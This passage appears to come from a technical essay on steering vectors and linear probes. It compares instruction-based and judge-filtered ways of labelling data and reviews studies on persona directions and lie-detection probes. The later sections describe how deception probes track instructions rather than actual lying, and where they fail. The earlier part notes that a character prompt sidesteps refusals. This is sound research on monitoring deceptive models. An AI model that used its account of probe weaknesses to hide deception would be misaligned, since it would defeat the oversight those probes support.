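A prompt telling the model that it is Petyr Baelish, a schemer from *Game of Thrones*, and that it is known for being cunning avoids the refusals, but playing Baelish involves much more than being cunning. Geng and colleagues built separate directions for the same trait from different pairs of characters, and these had a median correlation of only 0.595, compared with 0.003 for unrelated traits. Some of the disagreement must be noise, since each character contributed at most 30 answers. The rest may come from other features of the characters and their stories. Averaging over five characters reduces the effect of each one's peculiarities,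 but it can't remove what most cunning characters share, such as coldness.

The character prompts made the directions match human judgement better. Geng and colleagues compared how traits go together in the model and in people's ratings of fictional characters. On the 220 traits for which all three kinds of prompt worked, the correlation was 0.635 when the prompt named only the trait, which is most of the 0.775 reached when it also named a character. The gain may be overstated, because naming a character can bring in the combinations of traits that people see in that character.

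Refusals can also distort the direction if they end up in the negative group. This can happen when judge labels are used within a single instruction group, the approach that looked best in the additive model. If the instruction is to be evil, the high-scoring answers are evil and most of the low-scoring ones are refusals, so the direction contains "does not refuse" as well as "is evil". Adding it might make the model more compliant with requests of all kinds, which a researcher could mistake for an evil character. *Behavioral Couplings* allows refusals among its negative examples, but this matters less for a question about favourite animals. In the character-trait version of their method, Lu and colleagues have the judge give refusals a separate label instead of a low score, so they can be left out.

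If hardly any answers survive, the researcher could give up on filtering and use them all. This brings back instruction labels in the case where they are at their worst. Suppose 4% of the answers in the positive group are evil and 90% are refusals, while the negative group contains neither. With $r$ as the vector for refusing, the direction is

$$d = u + 0.04\,w + 0.9\,r.$$

Refusal has more than 20 times the weight of evil in this direction. Adding the direction could easily make the model refuse more often, and subtracting it could make the model less safe, the reverse of what its name suggests.

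### Borrowing answers from another model

The text can also come from a model that does show the trait. Lu and colleagues did something similar when they extracted role vectors for the pretrained version of Gemma 2 27B, which has had no chat training. They ran the chat version's answers through the pretrained model by teacher forcing and recorded its activations. The two models' vectors for the same role had a cosine similarity above 0.99.

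That number is less impressive than it looks because these role vectors are average activations with nothing subtracted, and most of an average activation has nothing to do with the role. In the smaller models that Sampedro Mazon and colleagues studied, activations with and without a role prompt had a cosine similarity of 0.98 to 0.99. A better comparison subtracts the average over all roles and then uses the main directions along which the roles differ. For the top three directions, the similarities between the two versions of Gemma were 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83. Borrowed text therefore seems to work reasonably well between two versions of the same model, but this is little evidence of how well it works between less closely related models.

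A researcher can also fine-tune a model until it has the trait. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, gave Llama-3.1-8B traits such as overconfidence and conflict avoidance to test methods for suppressing them. In one stage of training, they rewrote the answers to 5% of the prompts. In the next stage, they added pairs of answers for 5% of the prompts, with the preferred answer showing the trait. This was enough to induce every trait they tried.

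A model trained in this way shows the trait without an instruction, so it and the original model can answer the same prompts. If the activations came from each model separately, their difference could include anything else that the training changed. Teacher-forcing both sets of answers through the original model would avoid this, but it brings back the problem of text that the model would not have written.

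### How many answers are enough?

Geng et al., Lu et al. and Sampedro Mazon et al. all keep a role only if at least ten answers survive the filter. Ten is 11% of Sampedro Mazon et al.'s 90 answers, 7% of Geng et al.'s 150 and less than 1% of Lu et al.'s 1,200. With enough samples, almost any role will pass, including one that the model nearly always declines to play. If the model plays the role only for the mildest questions, or only under one of the five system prompts, the direction will reflect those questions or that prompt.

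Ten answers may also be too few to average out the noise. In the worked example, each of the 2,304 numbers in an activation had noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. With 300 and 475 surviving answers, this has almost no effect on the filtered direction, whose cosine with $w$ stays at 0.83. With ten on each side, the noise in the difference has a length of about

$$0.1 \times \sqrt{2304 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{10} + \tfrac{1}{10}\right)} \approx 2.1,$$

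and the cosine falls to 0.71.

Real directions can be steadier than this. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues repeated their extraction 30 times for each role, with at most 90 answers per run. At a sampling temperature of 1, which makes the answers vary, the average cosine similarity between runs for the same role was 0.91 to 0.98, depending on the role and the model. But every run used the same 90 questions, so the agreement might be lower with new ones. Agreement between runs also isn't evidence that the direction represents the behaviour, because $u$ is the same in every run.

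Filtering can leave too few answers at higher temperatures. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues had no usable data for Llama at a temperature of 1.5. They accepted only answers with the top grade, and no role reached ten such answers in any of the 30 runs. If they had also accepted a grade of 2, two roles would have reached ten in a few runs.

### Does the exact threshold matter?

Geng and colleagues tested whether stricter thresholds than their usual 30 and 70 changed the pattern of similarities between the directions for different traits. With thresholds of 20 and 80, the new pattern had a correlation of 0.998 with the original, and with 10 and 90 it was still 0.978. But at the strictest thresholds, only 112 of the 385 traits had enough answers to be compared.

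So the choice among strict thresholds seems to matter little, at least for the relations between traits. But Geng and colleagues had saved activations only for the answers that passed the original filter, so they could test stricter filters but could not compare filtering with not filtering.

The same threshold can also be stricter with one judge than with another. Wu and Henriksson had Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b grade the same 4,500 exam answers with the same rubrics. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average grades were 0.76, 0.71 and 0.53. These grades measure quality rather than a trait, but if trait scores vary as much, a threshold of 50 would keep many more answers with one judge than with another. A researcher who replaces the judge should therefore check how many answers pass the old threshold before reusing it.

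### How often is the judge wrong?

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* compared its judge, GPT-4.1-mini, with two human raters and found 91% agreement with each. For sycophancy, the raters agreed with the judge on 27 and 28 of 30 cases. Agreement was lowest for humour, at 86% to 87%. But each case paired an answer the judge had scored below 20 with one it had scored above 70. The result therefore shows that the judge can tell a clear example from a clear counterexample, but not how well it separates a 45 from a 55, which a threshold of 50 requires.

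Geng and colleagues tested the same judge on a more representative sample. Four people read 100 answers without knowing which trait the prompt had asked for. The judge agreed with these readers 73% of the time, about as often as two readers of the same answer agreed with each other (76%). Of the answers that passed the filter, 79% showed the intended trait according to the human majority, 15% were unclear and 6% showed the opposite trait. The filter also let through 37% of the answers in which people had not seen the intended trait.

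The additive model gives an idea of what such errors do to the direction. Count an answer that shows the trait as 1, an unclear one as 0.5 and one that shows the opposite as 0. The average is then 0.865 in the positive group and, if the errors are symmetrical, 0.135 in the negative group. The filtered direction becomes

$$d = u + 0.73\,w$$

instead of $u + w$, and its cosine with $w$ falls from 0.83 to 0.74. The judge's mistakes reduce the weight on the behaviour but not the weight on the instruction.

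### When the same judge filters and grades

Researchers usually evaluate a steering vector by having a language model judge score the steered answers. If the same judge also filtered the extraction data, its errors can affect the direction and then inflate the direction's score. Suppose the judge mistakes exclamation marks for flattery. The filter will then favour answers with exclamation marks in the positive group and answers without them in the negative group, so the direction will include a component for exclamation marks. Adding the direction produces more of them, and the judge gives higher flattery scores even if the model has not become any more likely to endorse a bad plan.

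Sampedro Mazon and colleagues used the same model, GPT-4.1-mini, to filter the answers, grade the steered ones, and predict which role an answer came from. They list this as a limitation, and their check against human judgement was small. One of them compared 50 pairs of answers, each with one answer the judge had graded 3 and one it had graded 2, and agreed with the judge on 38 of the 49 pairs that had a clear winner.

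In Qwen at a temperature of 1, steering raised scores on the steered role's own rubric by 24.7 percentage points more than on the other five, and adding random vectors had no clear effect. So steering didn't just make the answers more pleasing to the judge, which should have raised the scores for every role. But these checks can't detect a superficial sign that is specific to one role, such as legal vocabulary for a lawyer. For example, Llama named its occupation outright in 24% of answers when prompted with a role, but never when steered without a prompt. The vectors changed only slightly when rebuilt without such answers, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.945 to the originals.

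Using a second judge is an easy precaution. Lu and colleagues filtered with GPT-4.1-mini and classified the steered answers with DeepSeek-V3. *Behavioral Couplings* used two more models to rescore the answers from its main fine-tuning experiment, and the results hardly changed, but it did not do this for its steering experiments. A second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes, and two language models trained on similar text may both score an answer too highly because it contains exclamation marks.

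Human ratings collected for another purpose are more independent. Geng and colleagues measured activations along their 385 directions for quotations from 256 fictional characters not used in the extraction, then compared the results with people's ratings of the same characters. The median correlation was a modest 0.33, but neither circular grading nor an instruction can account for it, because no judge influenced the ratings and no system prompt specified a trait.

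The errors in this test also suggest that the directions follow how a character talks. Little John, Robin Hood's companion, speaks bluntly, and his lines were scored as cold and self-interested, although people who know the stories think of him as warm. A judge reading a single answer also has only the way the character talks to go by.

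## Which labelling rule gives directions that steer better?

No labelling rule has yet proved clearly better for steering. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis by Joschka Braun, compares instruction labels with answer-token labels fairly directly. The two kinds of direction steered about equally well on average, although the vectors themselves had little in common. The thesis doesn't cover judge labels, so the evidence about those comes from experiments designed for other purposes.

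### Seven recipes for each behaviour

Braun worked with 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, including corrigibility, a preference for immediate rewards, and support for various political and religious views. Each behaviour has its own set of questions with two possible answers. For each one, Braun built seven directions by combining three ingredients:

- an answer appended to the question, as in CAA;
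- an instruction before the question that encourages or discourages the behaviour;
- five example questions, with answers that show the behaviour or its opposite.

For corrigibility, the encouraging instruction tells the model to accept changes to its goals and always choose answers that allow them. In the recipe with all three ingredients, the positive copy starts with this instruction, continues with five examples with consenting answers, and ends with the question and the letter of the consenting answer. The negative copy uses the opposite instruction, example answers and final letter.

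| Ingredients | Source of the label | Where Braun reads the activation |
|---|---|---|
| Appended answer (CAA) | Answer token | At the answer |
| Instruction | Instruction | At the end of the prompt |
| Examples | Answers in the examples | At the end of the prompt |
| Instruction and examples | Both, in agreement | At the end of the prompt |
| Appended answer and instruction | Both, in agreement | At the answer |
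| Appended answer and examples | Both, in agreement | At the answer |
| All three | All three, in agreement | At the answer |

Each direction came from 250 questions. Braun added it at layer 13 with a coefficient of 1 and tested it on 500 new questions, which had no instruction or examples. The score was the change in the log odds of the answer that shows the behaviour. A question counted as moving the wrong way if steering lowered those log odds.

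### Different vectors, similar steering

Directions for the same behaviour had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, depending on which two recipes produced them. Sampling noise can't explain the low values, because two directions from the same recipe had a cosine above 0.99 when each used at least 200 questions. The position where the activations were read probably explains some of the low values. As Braun points out, the model is about to produce an answer at the end of the prompt, but after reading the answer it is about to produce whatever comes next, such as a closing bracket.

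Position is only part of the explanation. Four recipes include an appended answer, and Braun read all four at that answer, yet the cosines between their directions still ranged from 0.25 to 0.86. The three that add an instruction, examples or both had cosines of 0.61 or more with one another, so the 0.25 must be between plain CAA and one of those three. Adding an instruction or examples can therefore change a CAA direction a great deal, even at the same reading position.

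The choice of recipe made little difference to steering. All seven recipes raised the average score, and none was consistently best. Depending on the recipe, 29% to 43% of the test questions moved the wrong way. The choice of behaviour mattered far more. For the six most steerable behaviours, the log odds rose by 2.12 to 3.15 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 8 to 23, and 9.5% to 22.5% of questions moved the wrong way. For the six least steerable, about half of the questions moved the wrong way, and some recipes lowered the average score.

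Nearly perpendicular vectors can steer equally well because, as Venkatesh and Kurapath argue, components that later layers ignore don't change the output. Two vectors whose cosine is $c$ can both have a cosine of up to

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + c}{2}}$$

with the direction that later layers respond to. For $c = 0.07$ this is 0.73.

The recipes also tended to succeed on the same behaviours, with correlations often above 0.8. Braun concludes that unreliable steering is mainly due to how the model represents the behaviour, and that better training data cannot fix it. That may be too strong, because the correlations across individual questions were much lower, and directions from examples alone correlated negatively with many of the others. If only the behaviour and the question mattered, the same questions should fail with every recipe. The recipe seems to affect which questions fail, even if it hardly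 affects how many do.

### Consistent pairs are not enough

Braun found two signs that a CAA direction would steer a behaviour well: the differences between paired activations pointed in similar directions, and the positive and negative activations overlapped little along the steering direction.

Instruction labels should have done better than CAA by the first of these signs, because their pairs are much more consistent with each other. The direction from instructions had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with its final version for most behaviours after only ten pairs, whereas CAA needed about 150.

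We can estimate from this how much the individual pairs agree. Write the difference for pair $i$ as $m + e_i$, where $m$ is the average difference and $e_i$ is peculiar to the pair, and let $e_i$ be $r$ times as long as $m$. The average of $n$ pairs then has a cosine with $m$ of about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + r^2/n}}.$$

A cosine of 0.95 at $n = 10$ requires $r \approx 1.04$, so a single pair ($n = 1$) has a cosine of about 0.7 with the average. With CAA, the individual differences were about twice as long as their average for the most steerable behaviours and more than four times as long for the least steerable. These ratios correspond to cosines of about 0.5 and below 0.25.

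The additive model may explain why this extra agreement didn't help. Every question comes with an instruction to the same effect, so every difference contains roughly the same $u$, the instruction's contribution, and the pairs agree whether or not $u$ influences the answer. Agreement between pairs may help predict which behaviours will steer well with a given recipe, but it is a poor way to choose between recipes.

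Instruction labels do have a practical advantage here, since ten pairs are enough for a stable direction.

### What multiple choice leaves open

The thesis tests only Llama 2 7B Chat, which dates from 2023. Braun expects the results to carry over to other models, partly because of preliminary experiments.

The format of the test could also favour some recipes. The test questions have the same format as the questions for CAA, and Braun acknowledges that this may give directions from appended answers an advantage. Directions from instruction labels could also have an advantage, because Braun read the activations for them at the end of the prompt, where the model chooses its answer. We don't know which effect is larger.

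The recipes are also hard to compare because Braun seems to have added each direction without normalising its length, so a coefficient of 1 could mean a larger step for one recipe than for another. No pair of recipes differs only in the label. Replacing an appended answer with an instruction also changes the position where activations are read, and adding an instruction to an appended answer leaves the label unchanged.

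None of the recipes includes a check of whether the model would have obeyed the instruction. With one-token answers, a researcher could check this without a judge by looking at which answer the instructed model prefers, then discard the questions where it prefers the answer it wasn't told to give. This would be an easy way to test whether filtering improves a direction in this setting.

A tie on multiple-choice questions also may not hold for written answers. Raj tested CAA directions on 24 open-ended prompts per behaviour in four models, using layers and coefficients chosen beforehand on multiple-choice questions. A judge scored the answers from 0 to 4 without knowing which came from steered models.

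| Behaviour | Direction subtracted | No steering | Direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Only sycophancy changed as intended both when its direction was added and when it was subtracted. Subtracting the hallucination direction made the models hallucinate slightly more, if anything. If directions with good multiple-choice scores can differ this much in their effects on written answers, the directions from Braun's seven recipes might too.

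### Judge-filtered directions against prompts

In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) tested judge-filtered directions on written answers. They followed the persona-vector method for the traits evil, sycophancy and hallucination. For each trait and model, they started with 1,000 responses to positive instructions and 1,000 to negative ones.

A larger coefficient usually gives more of the trait but less coherent text, so a comparison at one arbitrary coefficient can favour either method. Heyman and Vandeputte instead adjusted the coefficient until the steered answers had a chosen average coherence, and compared trait scores there. The two levels they chose were 80 out of 100 and the coherence of the model's answers when it was prompted to show the trait.

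| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, coherence of 80 | Llama 3.1 8B, prompt's coherence | Qwen2.5 7B, coherence of 80 | Qwen2.5 7B, prompt's coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, one layer | 49.8 | 30.2 | 74.8 | 34.8 |
| Vector fitted to the response text, one layer | 88.4 | 44.0 | 69.5 | 51.8 |
| Vector fitted to prompted activations, one layer | 89.0 | 50.1 | 71.6 | 48.8 |
| The same, with strength varying by token | 98.8 | 74.7 | 83.3 | 60.9 |
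| Vectors fitted to prompted activations, all layers | 98.9 | 91.3 | 96.1 | 83.6 |
| Prompt | – | 95.7 | – | 71.6 |

At equal coherence, the difference of means gave Llama a trait score of 30.2, compared with 95.7 for the prompt. The label is not the main reason for this gap, because every steering method in the table used judge-filtered responses and others scored much higher. A different way of fitting the vector raised the score to 50.1, still with one constant vector at one layer. Varying the strength from token to token raised it to 74.7, and steering at every layer raised it to 91.3 even without that variation.

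Part of the reason may be that a constant vector changes the activations at every token by the same amount, whereas Heyman and Vandeputte found that an instruction changes them strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. When single-layer methods steered Llama 3.2 3B towards sycophancy, activations at the steered layer ended up further from the prompted ones than without steering.

To fit a vector to prompted activations, Heyman and Vandeputte took a response that the model had written under the instruction and ran it through the model with and without the instruction. The vector was trained to turn the activations from the run without the instruction into those from the run with it. The text is the same in both runs, so in the additive model the target is $u$ alone, while the filtered difference of means is $u + w$, where $w$ is the contribution of the behaviour. Yet at the same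 coherence as the prompt, the fitted vector did better in all three models they tested. In Llama 3.2 3B, it scored 57.4 and the difference of means scored 28.9.

This supports the idea that what an instruction leaves in the activations can help with steering, but it isn't a clean test of $u$ against $u + w$, because the fit also minimises the error in all later layers. That favours the parts of the vector that those layers use. A plain difference of means on the same text doesn't favour those parts.

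The fitting method also mattered on a second benchmark, with 500 concepts and responses from a stronger model. In Gemma 2 9B, the difference of means scored 0.322 out of 2, the vector fitted to prompted activations scored 0.903, and prompting scored 1.075.

Bas and Novak, whose directions seem to come from unfiltered responses, report much more favourable results for steering than Heyman and Vandeputte do. Steering scored 71.3 and prompting 69.4 on misaligned behaviours such as deception and manipulation, and steering was also slightly ahead on personality traits. But coherence averaged 49.3 across all their steered answers, compared with about 88 for prompted ones. The two sets of results may therefore disagree less than they appear to, and the difference between them isn't evidence that unfiltered directions steer better.

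### Different ways of eliciting the same trait

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* extracts all of its directions from judge-filtered text, but varies the prompts used to elicit the trait. Its pretrained models have not learned to follow system prompts, so the study required new prompts. For evil, it tested three formats. In the first, the prompt describes a character called Alex and the model continues a sentence such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet…". The second provides example conversations involving Alex, and the third provides example short stories.

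In OLMo-3-7B, the three directions had cosine similarities below 0.5 with one another, even though all were meant to represent evil and had passed the same filter. Each still raised the evil score in all three formats, but they seemed to produce somewhat different kinds of evil. For example, steering with the direction from conversations produced more harm justified by ideals and very little sadism.

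The results for a second model, Apertus-8B, show why the test format matters:

| Source of the direction | Effect on descriptions | Effect on conversations | Effect on stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 25.9 | 14.5 | 14.8 |
| Conversations | 12.7 | 18.6 | 5.3 |
| Stories | 23.0 | 11.1 | 21.3 |

Each direction did better than the other two in the format it came from. The direction from conversations would therefore rank first in a test that used only conversations, but far behind in one that used only stories. Braun suspects that CAA may have had this kind of advantage. It doesn't always occur, however. In OLMo, the direction from stories raised the score on conversations by 25.5, and the direction from conversations raised it by only 18.8.

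The OLMo results also show that a ranking can depend heavily on coherence and on the judge. Averaged over the formats, the direction from descriptions raised the evil score by 12.8 and the direction from stories by 12.2. But average coherence was 56.0 with descriptions and 71.6 with stories, so the direction from stories might well have had the larger effect at equal coherence. The direction from conversations had the smallest average effect of the three with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, but the highest average score when DeepSeek-V4-Flash did both the filtering and the grading.

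A low compliance rate didn't necessarily lead to a weak direction. Directions from OLMo pretraining checkpoints where few responses passed the filter sometimes steered as strongly as those from later checkpoints. This fits the additive model, in which a filtered direction is $u + w$ whatever the compliance rate, provided enough responses pass the filter.

### The missing ablation

To settle the question, a researcher would generate one set of responses to opposite instructions and build three directions from it: one from all the responses, labelled by instruction; one from only the responses that pass a judge filter; and one from the judge's scores alone. The model, questions, layer and reading position would stay the same. None of the experiments above compares filtered and unfiltered responses from the same set or relabels a fixed set of responses.

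*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* states that filtering is required for a meaningful direction, especially early in pretraining, when much of the text is incoherent. This is plausible, but the paper's main experiments all use filtering, so they cannot show how much worse the direction would be without it.

The study's closest equivalent to such an ablation is changing the judge. For the same trait and format, directions obtained by filtering with GPT-4.1-mini and with DeepSeek-V4-Flash had cosine similarities between 0.93 and 0.99. It isn't clear whether the second judge scored the same responses or new ones. Either way, changing the judge altered the direction much less than changing the format did.

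Two directions can be very similar overall and still differ noticeably in how much of the behaviour they contain, so high cosines like these don't show that filtering hardly matters. In the worked example with a compliance rate of 0.6, instruction labels gave $u + 0.55w$ and filtering gave $u + w$. The cosine between those two directions is 0.96, but filtering raises the cosine with $w$ from 0.64 to 0.83.

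The same example illustrates possible results of the ablation. If $u$ has no effect on later layers, the filtered direction should steer about 31% more strongly at equal length. If a step along $u$ is about 0.9 times as effective as an equal step along $w$, the two directions should steer equally strongly, and if $u$ is more effective than that, filtering should weaken steering. Without equal lengths, the filtered direction would steer more strongly in all of these cases, because it is the unfiltered one plus $0.45w$. Adding both at their original lengths could therefore make filtering appear responsible for an improvement that a larger coefficient would also have given.

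### Making the comparison fair

The obvious remedy is to give all directions the same length, but a step of a given length isn't equally large everywhere. Activations have different typical lengths in different layers and models. Raj therefore reports the strength of steering as

$$\eta = \frac{\lVert \alpha d \rVert}{\text{average } \lVert h \rVert},$$

where the average is over unsteered activations at the same layer. A value of 0.2 means that the added vector is a fifth as long as a typical activation.

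The choice of layer can also affect the comparison. Raj found that CAA worked best between layers 11 and 13 in Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, and between layers 17 and 19 in Qwen2.5 7B, which has 28. If the best layer also depends on the labelling rule, using a single fixed layer would favour one rule. But choosing the layer separately for each direction gives each one many chances to do well by luck. Raj addresses this by choosing the layer and coefficient on one set of questions and keeping them fixed for the final test on another. The effects held up well, with a rank correlation of 0.945 between the two sets.

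Testing a direction at one coefficient is also not enough to show how well it steers. Bas and Novak found that the trait score rises with the coefficient, reaches a peak and then falls, while coherence falls throughout. At a given coefficient, one direction may not have reached its peak and another may be past it. For a vegan persona, directions built from few examples peaked at lower coefficients than those built from many. Filtering reduces the number of responses, so the missing ablation would have to remove as many at random from the unfiltered group. Otherwise, the comparison would partly measure the effect of the amount of data.

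Even the choice of coherence level can change which vector steers best. In Heyman and Vandeputte's Qwen results, the difference of means beat both other constant single-layer vectors at a coherence of 80 but lost to both at the prompt's coherence. A curve of trait score against coherence would show this reversal, which a single number would hide.

Steering can also do damage other than reducing coherence. Raj limited the estimated loss on three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning to three percentage points, but accuracy on school mathematics problems, which were not part of those benchmarks, fell by 10.24 points on average. The result for most individual settings was too uncertain to count as a loss, but the average suggests that directions that produce similarly coherent output could still differ in their side effects.

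Experiments need controls to show that the label contributes anything. Across 109 combinations of model, behaviour and strength, Raj's CAA directions raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average. Random vectors of the same length and directions built from shuffled labels had almost no effect. Shuffling each rule's labels would be the more informative control for comparing labelling rules, since it keeps the texts and the reading position the same.

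Comparing directions at equal length can also give a different result from comparing them at equal coherence. If later layers don't use $u$, a direction from instruction labels looks worse than a filtered one at equal length. At equal coherence, a larger coefficient would make up for this, unless the additional $u$ makes the text less coherent. The comparison at equal coherence is enough for someone who only wants a working direction, but it could show no difference between two labelling rules even if one puts much more of the behaviour into the direction.

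## How can one tell whether a direction tracks the instruction or the behaviour?

A direction extracted by contrasting instructions to lie with instructions to be honest may reflect the instruction, the lying or both. The tests below either use responses where the behaviour doesn't match the instruction, or change one and keep the other fixed.

| Test | Result if the direction tracks the instruction | Result if it tracks the behaviour |
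|---|---|---|
| Score truthful answers given despite an instruction to lie | As high as instructed lies | As low as ordinary honest answers |
| Score lies that nobody requested | Low | High |
| Build a second direction from lies and honest answers under one instruction, and compare the two | Cosine near 0 | Cosine near 1 |
| Feed the model the same responses again without the system prompt | The gap between lies and honest answers disappears | The gap remains |
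| Steer on prompts without an instruction to lie | More lies only if the trace of the instruction causes lying | More lies, if later layers use the direction |
| Steer with random vectors of the same length | Less effect than the direction, if it works at all | The same |

Most real directions will fall between the two columns. To see where, we can rescale a direction's scores so that uninstructed honest answers average 0 and instructed lies average 1. In the additive model, where the instruction adds $u$ to the activation and the behaviour adds $w$, the other two cases then average

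$$s_{\text{instructed truth}} = \frac{\langle u, d\rangle}{\langle u + w, d\rangle}, \qquad s_{\text{unrequested lie}} = \frac{\langle w, d\rangle}{\langle u + w, d\rangle}.$$

With the lengths from the earlier worked example, a judge-filtered direction gives 0.31 for instructed truths and 0.69 for unrequested lies. A direction from instruction labels gives 0.45 and 0.55. Under the example's assumptions, the two numbers always add up to 1. If they don't in a real experiment, the language model may represent lying on request differently from lying unprompted.

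These averages are more informative than an AUC. With little noise, both directions would separate instructed lies from instructed truths perfectly, so both would have an AUC of 1, which would not show how much of each direction is $u$.

### When the model disobeys

Instruction-pair probes are a natural case for these tests. A probe is a classifier trained on activations, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced this kind in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, the method takes the honest and dishonest prompts of Zou and colleagues and follows each with the same factual statement, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal. A logistic regression then learns to predict which prompt preceded the statement.

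The researcher leaves out the last five tokens of the statement, so the activations come from "The blue whale is the", before the text shows whether the claim is true. The same statement follows both prompts, so its truth alone could not predict the label. But a true statement complies with the honest prompt and violates the deceptive one, and a probe could learn to detect that conflict. Dropping the end removes most of the tokens where the conflict would be visible. The remaining activations mainly reflect the state of a model that has been instructed to deceive but has not yet made a claim, which *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* calls deceptive intent.

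The paper trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma 2 9B. The choice of prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variance in their performance, and the choice of facts only 2.5%. We would expect this if the probes captured the effect of an instruction, although different prompts may also make the model prepare different kinds of lie.

On responses that the model wrote itself, the probe with the default prompts had an AUC of 0.984 in a game where the prompt openly calls for lying, but 0.374 on one part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie about facts they know. In one case, the model had to speak for Boeing and was allowed to downplay information. An airline executive asked whether the company had known about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive, as the instruction hypothesis predicts for a truthful answer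 under pressure to lie.

However, a probe that tracked only the pressure to lie would give similar scores to truths and lies told under the same pressure, so its AUC would be near 0.5, not 0.374. The lower AUC means that the probe tended to score truths as more deceptive than lies. The paper suggests that the probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the role requires a lie. It could have learned this from the training data, where every true statement after the deceptive prompt went against the instruction, but the five missing tokens should have removed much of that signal.

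Jayabahu examined disobedience more directly in his game with a secret bit. He trained each instruction-pair probe on all but one wording of the instructions and tested it on the remaining one. Under the deceptive instruction, only two of the five wordings produced at least 25 lies and 25 truthful answers to a rival. For those two, the AUCs for distinguishing lies from truthful answers were 0.607 and 0.080. The first is close to what the instruction hypothesis predicts, and the second fits neither hypothesis. Each result comes from a different probe and a different wording, so the comparison mainly shows that one test prompt is not enough.

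Good performance on the usual held-out data does not rule out such failures. Jayabahu also trained two truth probes on different system prompts for Llama-3.1-8B, using only answers to allies, where the instruction calls for the truth. Both were 100% accurate on new answers to allies, so a researcher could not have used those answers to choose between them. When both were tested on the same answers to rivals, one had an AUC of 0.080 for the true bit and the other 0.986.

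### Lies that nobody requested

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* compares spontaneous and instructed lies in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Every prompt contains a scenario, a fact and a question about that fact. The instructed prompts also contain an order to answer honestly, to fabricate or to omit relevant information, and that order determines the response's label.

The spontaneous prompts contain a temptation to be dishonest instead. In one, the model compiles a factory's safety logs and knows that a failed guard led to an injury. The user asks whether a guard failure caused an injury, and reporting it would bring heavy fines. GPT-4.1 mini judged whether each answer was honest. None of these prompts contains an instruction about honesty, so this part of the study applies judge labels within one instruction group. In the additive model, the spontaneous direction is therefore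 $w$ alone, apart from noise and differences between scenarios.

At layer 35 of 80, averaged over the response tokens, the instructed and spontaneous directions had a cosine similarity of 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission. Two random vectors would have a cosine of about 0.011. So the two directions share a component, but a large part of each is different.

For fabrication, the judge scored instructed lies above 90 out of 100 and instructed honest answers near 0, so the model mostly complied and the instructed direction should be close to $u + w$. If $u$ and $w$ are at right angles, the instructed direction's cosine of 0.519 with $w$ means that $u$ is about 1.6 times as long as $w$. The true ratio may be lower, because noise also reduces the cosine. A researcher can estimate the effect of noise in the spontaneous direction by extracting that direction twice from separate sets of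 responses. If the two versions have a cosine of $r$, the noise multiplies the spontaneous direction's cosine with any other direction by about $\sqrt{r}$. With $r = 0.7$, for example, the measured 0.519 would be about 0.62 without this noise.

The study also trained probes on one kind of lie and tested them on the other. Judging by the reported accuracies, the spontaneous test set contained 134 lies and 134 honest answers. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on lies and on honest answers, so guessing gives 0.5.

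| Training activations | Test activations | Balanced accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed, response | Instructed, response | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous, response | Instructed, response | 0.980 | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous, response | Spontaneous, response | 0.934 | 0.981 |
| Instructed, last prompt token | Spontaneous, response | 0.893 | 0.918 |
| Spontaneous, last prompt token | Spontaneous, last prompt token | 0.530 | 0.604 |

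Probes trained on spontaneous lies transferred better than probes trained on instructed lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.980 compared with at most 0.893.

The gap was much larger when the probes had to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty. Probes trained on instructed responses correctly classified 99.5% of the honest spontaneous answers, but only 39% of the omissions and 16% of the fabrications. The additive model predicts this kind of failure if $u$ is longer than $w$, because unrequested lies then fall below the probe's threshold. Some of the errors may also come from confusing the two kinds of lie.

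The paper offers two other explanations. Spontaneous lies may leave subtler traces, which would force a probe to learn something more general. The judge's labels are noisier than labels taken from an instruction, which may make a probe rely less on features specific to one setting.

### The same responses under another prompt

A researcher can also keep the responses and change the prompt. The simplest way is to delete the system prompt, teacher-force each response again, and measure how much of the score gap between lies and honest answers remains. In the additive model, the remaining share equals the rescaled score for an unrequested lie, which is 0.69 for the filtered direction and 0.55 for the direction from instruction labels. If the two tests give different results, the reason may be that lies told on request are worded differently from spontaneous ones. For instance, a response that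 begins by announcing a made-up answer reveals the instruction even without the prompt.

Another version puts both responses under the same prompt. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) did this with 8,916 responses from Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Each model answered yes-or-no questions as a helpful assistant, and again as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist who thinks the Moon landing was filmed on a set. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the default assistant would consistently say, even if it suited the character.

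In the original data, the system prompt predicts the label perfectly, so a probe that only recognised conspiracy theorists would appear to detect lies very well. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore teacher-forced both the assistant's true answers and the character's false answers under the character's prompt. Many of the eight existing probes they tested failed to separate true from false answers, particularly in this setting.

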